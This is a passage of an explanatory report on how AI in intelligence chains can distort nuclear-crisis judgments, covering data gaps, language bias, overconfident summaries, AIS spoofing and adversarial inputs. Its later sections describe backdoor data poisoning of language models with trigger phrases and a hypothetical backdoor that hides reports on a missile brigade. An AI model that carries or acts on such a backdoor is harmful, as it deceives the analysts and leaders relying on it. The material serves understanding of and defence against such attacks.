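# How AI-processed intelligence and manipulated information affect misperception in nuclear crises

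## What is misperception in a nuclear crisis, and where does AI enter the intelligence?

In a nuclear crisis, each side's leaders must judge whether the other side is about to attack, using intelligence that is incomplete, often late and sometimes false. If they see an attack coming when there is none, they may strike first and start the war they feared. They may also miss a real attack and lose weapons, or the means of giving orders, before they can respond. Both errors are cases of misperception, which political scientists have studied since the Cold War. Armed forces have added a newer part to the problem by beginning to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and interpret the intelligence.

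Analysts disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States notes that a president can always hold fire and gather more information, but that this may sometimes leave the country worse off, for instance if an attack is about to destroy its nuclear forces or cut off its command. Defenders of the present American posture, whose case the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) summarises, reply that US forces can withstand a first attack and that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning. If they are right, a state whose weapons would survive an attack does less harm by missing a real one than by launching on a false warning. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer judge that large and varied forces will probably stay secure, while smaller ones may become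 more vulnerable. A government that doubts its weapons would survive has more reason to act on an uncertain warning.

### Jervis's account of misperception

In *War and Misperception*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) used "misperception" broadly to include inaccurate inferences, miscalculations of consequences and misjudgements of how others will react to a policy. In a nuclear crisis, the errors that matter most are wrong beliefs about what an adversary is doing, can do or intends. These beliefs do not always come from poor reasoning. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong, both interpreted each ambiguous German move to fit what they already believed.

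Jervis thought the evidence that people tend to see what they expect to see was overwhelming. The tendency is strongest when the data are ambiguous. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with suit and colour reversed. People recognised the odd cards less readily than the normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. Jervis did not regard the tendency as simply irrational, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and an analyst who revised the theory at every stray report would never hold a steady view. He criticised officials for settling on a view too early and then clinging to it.

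Governments also overestimate how coordinated other governments are. Officials see the confusion behind their own policy but only the results of the other side's, so they mistake local initiative or error for part of a plan. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa acted provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute, and each government mistook the other side's provocations for official policy. Similarly, in a nuclear crisis, a commander could move missiles on his own initiative and an adversary could mistake the move for a national decision to go to war.

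Another misperception is the belief that one's own intentions are obvious to others. Jervis observed that the Soviet missiles in Cuba surprised Washington in 1962 partly because American officials had assumed Moscow understood that deploying them would be unacceptable. This belief does more harm when the intentions are peaceful. A government that thinks its defensive intent is obvious cannot easily recognise that fear is driving its adversary's countermeasures, and mistakes them for aggression.

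Jervis argued that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are, but he added that correcting for this might not serve them. They have to compare the expected harm (probability times severity) of a needless cycle of arms and tension with that of wrongly trusting an enemy. In peacetime, suspicion can be the less harmful mistake. The comparison shifts when leaders are deciding whether to launch, because acting on unfounded suspicion would then start a nuclear war.

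Jervis found it hard to see how two sides that both knew how destructive nuclear war would be could start one, unless one side's leaders came to believe that war was inevitable. They would then be choosing between striking first and being struck first. That choice is more dangerous because people tend to take risks to avoid a certain loss. Most people, for example, prefer a 20 per cent chance of losing $55 to a certain loss of $10, although the gamble loses $11 on average. Leaders who think that an enormous loss is otherwise almost certain may likewise launch a first strike that offers a small chance of avoiding it. Jervis expected situations that bleak to be extremely rare, and noted that even in the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy put the chance of war no higher than 50 per cent.

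### Strategic and tactical warning

Warning of an attack comes in two forms. Strategic warning comes from signs over days or weeks that an adversary is preparing to attack, such as bombers dispersing or mobile launchers leaving their garrisons. Tactical warning comes when satellites or radar detect that an attack has begun. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* similarly distinguishes two decision windows. The Cuban missile crisis left 13 days for discovery and diplomacy, but once the Soviet missiles in Cuba became operational, American commanders would have had only minutes to answer a launch.

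When adversaries are far apart, tactical warning leaves a short but usable time to respond. A missile from the far side of the planet reaches the United States in about 30 minutes and one from a forward-deployed submarine in about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives a figure of about 10 minutes for the extreme case, a submarine missile on a low trajectory. Detecting the attack and transmitting an order take up part of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites an estimate by analysts that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

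Neighbouring states have less time. According to NTI, a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates flight times as short as 300 seconds. NTI considers it extremely unlikely that warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did. An opinion piece in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, correctly objects that such times are not unique to the subcontinent, since Cold War Europe also had nuclear missiles stationed close by, but this does not give leaders any more time to decide.

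AI therefore plays a different role in the two settings. Between Washington and Moscow, faster processing of sensor data might give a leader a few more minutes. Between India and Pakistan, tactical warning is of little use with or without AI, so leaders must rely on strategic warning, which depends on someone's interpretation of troop movements, statements and intercepted messages. The habits Jervis described can affect judgment most here, because this material is ambiguous.

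### Three kinds of escalation, and entanglement

The literature that SIPRI reviews distinguishes three ways a conflict can escalate towards nuclear use. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee the effect on its adversary, usually because the act crosses a threshold that matters to the other side. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act.

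Misperception can cause any of these. A government that strikes first because it wrongly believes a nuclear attack is imminent has escalated deliberately. A government that bombs a radar without knowing that the adversary relies on it for nuclear warning has escalated inadvertently. A launch in response to a false alarm is harder to classify, because the leader intends to give the order but is responding to an attack that does not exist.

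Entanglement, the sharing of sensors, links, bases or missiles between nuclear and conventional forces, makes the inadvertent kind more likely. US early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks. Russia's Iskander system launches missiles that may carry either type of warhead, so an observer who sees a battery leave its base cannot tell from the launcher which type it carries. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI to mount a cyberattack on a space system supporting both kinds of force, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Because of entanglement, AI used only for conventional intelligence can also affect nuclear risk by shaping what a leader believes about nuclear weapons.

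### One report, from sensor to leader

Suppose that during a border crisis, a satellite photographs six long vehicles under camouflage netting on a road outside an adversary's missile base. The photograph must go through collection, processing, analysis and briefing before a leader makes any decision based on it.

At the collection stage, software can help choose which sites satellites revisit and can monitor the sensors themselves. India plans a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites (SIPRI, 2024). Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that unusual patterns in sensor readings can reveal faulty equipment, which is useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The danger is uneven coverage. If the software keeps sending satellites back to places where it has found launchers before, images of those places accumulate while other roads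 go unphotographed, and the intelligence comes to reflect the expectations that guided its collection.

Processing labels the objects in an image. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency plans to spend heavily over five years on data labelling so that machine-learning models, which learn patterns from examples, can analyse satellite imagery. For missile warning, Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In the invented case, a model might label the six vehicles as mobile launchers when they are fuel trucks. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one. Even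 a correct label omits the netting, the blur and the model's own uncertainty unless someone has designed the system to pass them on.

At the analysis stage, analysts must work out what the sighting of the vehicles means. A decision-support system, which sorts, summarises or ranks information for a person who decides, can set the sighting beside radio traffic and the record of past exercises. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine sources in this way and find connections human analysts might miss. According to SIPRI, AI may excel at prediction where physical laws govern the outcome, as with a ballistic missile's point of impact, but may fail where it must infer intentions from actions. More data can show whether six launchers have left their base, but a photograph of them looks the same whether the adversary moved them to attack or to protect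 them from attack. Jervis compared this problem to that of an observer using one eye, for whom a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can make the same pattern on the retina. Although models have improved quickly, a better model does not supply evidence missing from the photograph.

Briefing compresses the analysis into a page or a few minutes of talk. A language model can draft the page in seconds, but it can also hallucinate, presenting a false statement as fact. SIPRI also warns that layout and wording can lead a reader to escalatory conclusions even when the system recommends nothing. For example, the invented photograph could be described as "the adversary has dispersed its launchers" or as "six vehicles, possibly launchers, have left one base".

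People misread warnings long before software processed intelligence. On 27 November 1941, Washington told General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short, whose command worried chiefly about sabotage, thought the phrase meant sabotage. Washington also wrongly believed that he had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a surprise attack. Jervis hypothesized from such cases that misunderstanding is likely when sender and receiver bring different background knowledge to a message, especially if each assumes that the other shares theirs. A leader who reads an AI-generated summary may similarly assume that it reflects everything an experienced analyst would have considered.

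At the decision stage, a system could also recommend a response. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is most dangerous here because time is shortest. SIPRI observes that even people who fully understand a system's logic may lack the time to check its output. How far a wrong assessment gets before someone catches it depends on how the state keeps its nuclear forces. Russia and the United States keep forces that can launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover an error.

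Small errors add up along such a chain. If each of the four stages before the decision passed on a true picture 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, the leader would receive a true picture about 81% of the time. In practice, the errors are not independent. A good analyst catches a bad label, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov caught a false alarm in 1983, but one who trusts it passes the error on with a human endorsement.

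### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear warning and command

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States used rule-based AI, software that follows rules its developers wrote, in parts of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the people, sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. SIPRI reports that missile-warning systems still rely on such rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Agahi therefore calls the existing systems semi-automated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the American system also draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

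Machine learning is harder to trace. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people who sum up American policy as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) are profoundly wrong. He expects AI throughout the system and large benefits for early warning. NC3 also consists of many systems, so a government can use AI in some of them and not in others. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in the United States alone, compared with 204 in the May 2025 edition.

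Less public evidence is available elsewhere. SIPRI says secrecy severely limits information on states' plans and practices, and its Russian example, an AI control capability for the S-500 air-defence system, comes from press reports. Public sources do not establish whether a machine-learning model is now used anywhere between a warning sensor and a head of state.

Governments have been more forthcoming about the launch decision. By mid-2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment addresses the fear that a machine could launch weapons by itself, but it doesn't cover the intelligence behind a human decision. A president could keep the commitment and still base the decision on an assessment for which software selected the image, identified the six vehicles on the road, inferred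 their likely purpose and wrote the summary.

The American statement of 2022 goes further by also keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision. But that person can correct a report only with enough time, access to the underlying evidence and some reason to doubt it. SIPRI sees the main danger of decision-support systems in the loss of such conditions for human judgement, much more than in the removal of people from the process. Pledges about nuclear decisions also do not cover the conventional intelligence that reaches the same leaders. Agahi reports that the US military used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets because it was faster.

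## How do gaps and biases in data distort an AI system's threat assessment?

An AI system can misjudge a threat even when every sensor works and nobody is trying to deceive it. A model has few past crises to learn from, and the records of those crises reflect what intelligence services chose to watch and what their analysts suspected at the time.

### Why no model can learn nuclear attack from examples

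Developers normally teach a model to recognise something by showing it many labelled examples, but they have no examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state because none has ever happened. The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, came from aircraft and hit a country without nuclear weapons. Missile tests fill part of the gap, because a rocket produces much the same hot plume whatever its purpose, but they do not show what an adversary does in the days before a war. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, warns that the scarcity of launch data may make even an early-warning classifier less accurate. SIPRI adds that examples from a world of several rival nuclear powers are especially rare.

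Developers therefore make their own examples. In February 2024 SpaceNews, a trade publication, reported that the US Space Development Agency had given EpiSci a two-year, $1.6 million contract for software to detect hypersonic missiles in satellite data. EpiSci planned to demonstrate the software on Raytheon's missile-defence simulators, starting with the simulated view from one satellite and gradually adding more. Slingshot Aerospace also used simulated data for Agatha, a program that picks out oddly behaving satellites in large constellations. According to Payload, a space-industry newsletter, the company trained Agatha on computer-generated data for 30 constellations, some of it representing hostile behaviour, and also simulated the sensors and their errors.

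A simulated attacker behaves as its programmer guessed an attacker would, and a model trained on the simulation learns that guess as fact. Slingshot could check some of Agatha's results by asking a satellite's owner whether it had malfunctioned, but an intelligence service could not trust a rival commander to say whether his launchers were preparing to fire. Data from military exercises comes from real soldiers and vehicles, but a force that is rehearsing has little need to hide, while one planning a surprise attack might skip the most visible steps.

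Simulated images also differ physically from real ones. Detectors trained only on synthetic infrared images often do worse on real ones, according to *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), because the simulation does not quite reproduce how heat spreads or how a sensor adds noise. As a remedy, the paper examines training first on synthetic images and then on a small number of real ones. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites clear gains from adding synthetic images to real ones. Both approaches need some real examples. Engineers can get these for drones and tanks, but not for a genuine preparation for nuclear attack, which nobody can stage.

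### A dispersal for safety that looks like preparation for attack

Suppose a country builds a classifier to watch a rival's mobile missile launchers. Its developers have records of 900 peacetime movements, in which two or three launchers typically leave their base, drive a familiar route and return within days. The rival has never attacked, so the developers add 100 simulated attack preparations. In each of these, at least twelve launchers leave in one night, split up and stop using their radios. The classifier separates the two groups perfectly when tested on held-back examples.

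Then, in a crisis, the rival fears that a first strike will destroy its launchers in their shelters, so it sends fourteen of them into the forest overnight with their radios off. The classifier labels this, with near certainty, as preparation for an attack.

Every observation behind that report is correct. The error comes from distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. The crisis changed the rival's normal behavior, and the classifier had only two labels, neither of which was "dispersal for safety". Its perfect test score showed that it could distinguish routine driving from the developers' idea of an attack, but no one had tested whether it could distinguish a frightened adversary from an aggressive one, as the crisis required.

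The developers could add the missing label, but the two kinds of movement may look identical at first, as with the six vehicles on the road. If the developers simulated 100 safety dispersals that looked just like the 100 attack preparations, a well-trained classifier would estimate a 50% chance of attack. If they simulated 300, the estimate would fall to 25%, even though the rival's behaviour was the same. The estimate would change only because the developers had written more examples of safety dispersals. A leader who read "25%" in a briefing would probably mistake it for a finding about the rival.

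Launcher movements, fuel deliveries and radio traffic are proxies for intent, which an analyst cannot measure directly. They all measure activity, and fear can produce as much activity as aggression. The most useful clue may also be missing from the database. If it records only the rival's movements, a dispersal made in response to one's own bomber flights will look unprovoked. Official statements do not settle the matter either, because nuclear-armed states often keep their red lines vague on purpose, as SIPRI points out.

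### Old suspicions and uneven collection

A model trained on analysts' labels can reproduce their suspicions. If, for example, analysts in an earlier period of tension marked every unexplained night movement as "hostile preparation", and nobody ever learned the real purpose of those movements, a model trained on the labels will classify similar movements as hostile. Testing will not expose the fault if the same analysts labelled the test cases, because the model scores well by matching their labels. Jervis found that people tend to see what they expect, and the software would show the same bias long after the analysts had retired. The Soviet RYaN computer model of the 1980s was open to this fault because it drew partly on reports from officers under orders to look for signs of a Western attack.

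An AI system's classification errors can all run in one direction. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) reports that, in tests on political violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, Google's Gemma model classified up to 18.29% of legitimate battles as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. An overall accuracy figure would not show this bias. If a warning system were similarly biased towards reporting "attack preparation", its errors would not cancel out as reports accumulated, and ten ambiguous sightings would look like ten signs of an attack.

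Uneven collection can make one rival look more active than another. Suppose two missile bases each have launchers on the road one day in ten. If satellites photograph the first every day and the second once a week, they will yield about 36 sightings a year at the first and five at the second. A model that counted sightings would rate the first base as seven times as active. Dividing by the number of photographs fixes this, but only if the photographs that showed nothing were also recorded. A harder problem is that the information available on nuclear forces and command systems differs significantly from state to state, according to SIPRI. A model might then judge a poorly observed rival by the habits of a well-observed one. In a fast crisis, collection may also fall behind events, so that even a good model describes out-of-date deployments.

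### How the language of a question changes the answer

Language models learn mostly from text, and accounts of a conflict differ between languages. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish ones. The estimates were 34% lower (±11 points) in the attacker's language. The model was also more likely in that language to deny that the strike had happened or to describe an attack by the other side.

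One proposed explanation is that deadly strikes get heavy coverage in the language of the people they hit. The model had trouble matching little-known strikes to their death tolls and seems to have supplied numbers from better-known ones. Its estimates in both languages were higher than the tolls Arabic news outlets reported in the days after the strikes. A simpler check on GPT-4 showed the same trend, but both models are now old.

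Current models also answer differently in different languages, at least on matters of opinion. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, ten with a pro-Russian framing and ten with a pro-Ukrainian one. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones to get a balance between −100 and 100. The balance was pro-Ukrainian in every language, but much more so in Ukrainian (−70.49) than in Russian (−44.97) or Mandarin (−42.72). Across 35 countries, public opinion of Russia tended to be more favourable where answers in the country's official languages leaned more towards Russia (a correlation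 of 0.57).

Chupilkin chose the experiment's statements, so they do not represent all possible claims about the war. Chupilkin also did not trace the pattern to particular training texts, and agreeing with an opinion is different from assessing a threat. Still, officials in two capitals could ask the same model the same question in their own languages and start from different accounts without knowing it. Consulting a second model would be a weaker check than it seems, because all three models tested showed broadly similar geographical patterns.

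Other results vary more between models. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) found that, in a simulated dispute, Llama-4 tended to become more coercive in Turkish than in English, while Gemini-3.1-Pro became more cooperative. If this finding is right, a user has to test a model in a given language to know which way it will lean.

The language of the sources also matters. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted contradictions in collections of news articles, so that one article named one person as head of a company and another, often in a different language, named someone else. They asked 12 models for the name. With about 25,000 words to search, GPT-5.2 gave one name without mentioning the other in 2,385 of 2,400 queries. The test was somewhat harsh, since the models were told to answer with only the full name and used the lowest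 setting for step-by-step reasoning. But most contradictions still went unmentioned in a smaller set of tests without the name-only instruction.

Most of the models also chose the Russian version less often than chance would explain. GPT-5 mini chose the English version over one in another language 221 times, but the Russian version only 38 times. Models generally favoured the version in the language of the question. An English-speaking analyst might therefore never learn that a Russian source contradicts an English one. Telling the model to look for contradictions helps, but in earlier research that Östling and Kurfalı cite, the best models with such instructions caught only about 60% of planted contradictions.

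### Fluent summaries and false confidence

A language model can write a guess as smoothly as a well-supported claim. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions that didn't specify what they referred to, as if an officer asked whether "the brigade" had moved without saying which one. The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of these prompts and answered the rest. The wording of the answers didn't reveal that they were guesses. The tone of an intelligence summary would therefore do little to help a reader spot hallucinations.

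Summaries can also remove doubts that the sources did express. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined condensed transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "I suppose", mostly became less common, while formal expressions of uncertainty increased by a smaller amount. Intercepted conversations are full of informal hedges, so a summary could easily turn "They might be going tomorrow, I don't know" into "the unit will leave tomorrow".

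Asking a language model for accuracy does not reliably prevent it from overgeneralizing when it summarizes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared a plain request for a summary with one that stressed accuracy. The odds that the summary contained an overly general conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy request. The size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and the result may not apply to intelligence reports, since the study used scientific abstracts. Still, a commander should not assume that asking for accuracy makes a summary safer.

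An AI system can misinterpret a caveat even when it preserves the wording. Intelligence services use standard scales of words such as "likely" and "unlikely" to express probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models turned such words into numbers much as people do, but the models' prior beliefs about the statement distorted the results. If a model's training text made an attack by a certain rival seem plausible, the model might read an analyst's "unlikely" as a higher probability than the analyst meant.

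Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an earlier experiment with five models and 10,000 reasoning problems, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 22 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. Newer models may do better, but judging an adversary's intentions in a crisis is surely a hard question.

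*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on reports about hackers, where their output can be compared with known answers. Warnings of nuclear attack can't be checked this way. Testing whether a system's 80% warnings deserve 80% confidence would require counting how many of them preceded an attack, and no such attack has occurred.

More capable models do not necessarily solve the problem, because a user can push them towards a conclusion. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on artificial data with known answers. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by a prompt that favoured one conclusion. A worried official who asks for "evidence that they are preparing to strike" applies this kind of pressure, perhaps without noticing.

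### When AI-written reports become evidence

An AI system can mistake repetitions of an AI-written claim for independent evidence. Suppose an image model labels some vehicles in a photograph "probable launchers", and a language model then writes that "launchers have left the base". Two briefings quote the sentence. The next day, another system searches the database and finds three documents that agree, although all three are based on the same photograph.

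Language models seem poorly suited to noticing when several reports repeat the same unverified claim. Östling and Kurfalı review earlier experiments in which models relied more on claims that appeared several times, and in which repetition could lead them to prefer an unreliable source to a credible one. The mistake lasts longer if developers train the next model on the stored reports, because a guess in a report, such as one about some vehicles, then becomes a training label. Human analysts can also cite one another for the same claim, but software can do this faster and in prose that no longer shows where the claim came from.

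### Which errors more data would mend

Some of these faults have practical fixes. More balanced satellite coverage of the two missile bases would correct the comparison between them, and recording each report's origin would keep a system from counting the same photograph more than once. Better training material can also help. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, models adapted to African conflicts came close to erring equally in both directions, although some bias linked to the actors involved remained. A government could also train a model on its classified nuclear data, but SIPRI warns that the model's reasoning would be even harder to check because so few people are allowed to see such data.

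More data would not fix other faults. More photographs would not reveal a motive, and better simulations of an attack would still not be records of a real one. Tamburrini adds that a statistical classifier can always make mistakes, however good its training data, so people must verify any warning it gives. Checking may take up the time the software was supposed to save.

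## How can an adversary mislead sensors and the AI that reads them?

Thin data and old suspicions can distort a threat assessment, and an adversary who knows that software reads the intelligence can also distort it on purpose. The adversary can send a sensor a false signal, alter an object so that a classifier mislabels it, or plant false text where a language model will learn from it or look it up. Militaries used deception long before AI. In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic to convince Germany that the main invasion would come near Calais, where German commanders already expected it. AI adds new risks because a classifier can make mistakes that no human observer would make, and a trick that fools one copy of a model will usually fool the others.

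### False positions and false echoes

Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a real one. Satellite navigation is vulnerable because a receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, which a stronger transmitter nearby can imitate. Ship tracking is also vulnerable because nothing in a ship's broadcast proves who sent it. Most large vessels on international voyages must use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that broadcasts a ship's identity and position to prevent collisions. Some operators falsify their own ships' positions. Global Fishing Watch found that four tankers broadcast false tracks in the western Black Sea in February 2023 while they were hundreds of miles away.

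The best-documented military case began on 4 and 5 February 2021, when AIS showed nine Swedish warships apparently on manoeuvres. The Swedish navy told a newspaper that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the environmental non-profits SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then found a pattern in the details of the AIS messages that genuine ones lacked. He searched a global database for the same pattern, as he describes in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. He found it in tracks from August 2020 to July 2021 for nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European.

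Bergman confirmed the forgery for 15 ships from seven countries by comparing their tracks with satellite images. Whenever the pattern appeared and an image was available, the image showed no such ship at the reported position. Images did show the same ships at their reported positions when they broadcast normally. One set of tracks put the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, but that day's image showed none of them, and photographs and news reports placed them in port elsewhere.

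Confirmed and suspected false tracks showed 11 warships of NATO and its allies entering Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or the disputed waters around Crimea. One placed the American destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters. No satellite image was available to check this track, but Bergman doubted it, partly because a real incursion would probably have provoked a Russian reaction and news coverage. Suspected false tracks also showed two Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters.

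On 18 and 19 June 2021, false AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed both ships still docked in Odessa. Four days later, the Defender did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. The Defender was broadcasting its true position that day. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the ship had not been broadcasting, a false track could easily have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively.

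Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks. Todd Humphreys, whose comments the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory published, said it was easy to fake such a signal, so the forgery alone does not point to a government. Someone put plausible false warship positions into data that professionals use, but the case doesn't show that any government believed them. A program that simply flagged ships crossing a boundary would have reported the false tracks as incursions, whereas Bergman's program exposed the fakes in bulk. But his search relied on a flaw in the forgeries, which a more careful forger could remove. Analysts would then need satellite images, and the radar satellite he used photographs a given place in Europe only about every other day, which is slow for a naval confrontation.

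Decoys are harder to expose with a photograph because there is a real object, such as an inflatable launcher parked in a forest, for both cameras and radar to detect. Radar measures distance by timing an echo, so a device that returns an altered copy of the pulse can also make the radar detect an object that does not exist. Either method can produce the patterns a classifier has been trained to recognize, even if every part of the system is working properly.

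### Small changes that make a classifier err

A classifier converts an image to numbers and calculates a score from them. An adversary who understands the calculation can change the score without visibly changing the image. Researchers call an image or object prepared this way an adversarial input.

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results to get a score, and reports a launcher if the score is above zero. A photograph of a real launcher scores 15. An adversary changes every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.002, but together they lower it by 20, to −5, so the classifier reports no launcher. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score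 by about 0.2. So a model that copes well with ordinary blur and noise may still fail against an adversary. Modern classifiers are far more complicated, but many have the same weakness.

The trick can also work on solid objects. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern designed to fool an image classifier, which labelled it a rifle from most angles. Similar patterns could in principle stop a classifier from recognising a missile launcher or make it mistake a fuel truck for one.

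Fooling a classifier is harder when its images come from a satellite. The adversary can paint a vehicle but can't edit the image, so the paint has to work despite haze, shadows, the angle of view and coarse resolution. The adversary also needs access to the classifier, or a good enough copy to practise on, and can't easily find out whether the trick worked. No government is publicly known to have used an adversarial input against another's nuclear intelligence. For now, ordinary camouflage and decoys are probably the greater danger, because they can fool both the software and the analyst who checks its output.

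### Poisoning what a language model learns

Data poisoning attacks a model earlier, through its training data. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the public web, and had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of that text to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

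Models of every size trained on 250 poisoned documents produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this did not weaken the effect. Routine testing can miss such a backdoor because the fault appears only when someone types the trigger.

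The finding does not show that 250 web pages can make a model state a false claim as fact. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and nothing else in the training text teaches the model to respond to the trigger differently. A false claim about a missile base would have to outweigh everything else in the training text about that base. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that attackers' main difficulty was always getting documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German.

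Poisoned examples at a later stage of training produced a more harmful behaviour, teaching a model to answer dangerous requests whenever a trigger was present. Again, the number of examples mattered more than their share of the training data. An intelligence service that adapts a commercial model to its own reports would run a similar stage, usually on data that outsiders can't reach. A backdoor that made a model leave out reports about one missile brigade is therefore conceivable, but it would probably require an insider or a corrupt contractor, and no one has publicly demonstrated it.

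### Does the Pravda network change chatbots' answers?

A cruder approach is to fill the web with false pages and wait for AI systems to pick them up. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Its pages could affect a chatbot if a developer trains the underlying model on them, or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web for an answer.

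Evidence for the training route is thin. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. But the large open model that DFRLab tested was trained only on text up to December 2023, before most of these pages existed. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce material from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Presence in the archive is therefore not enough to make a model reproduce a text, and reproducing an article is different from repeating its claims when a user asks a question.

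The sharper dispute is about retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in the rest.

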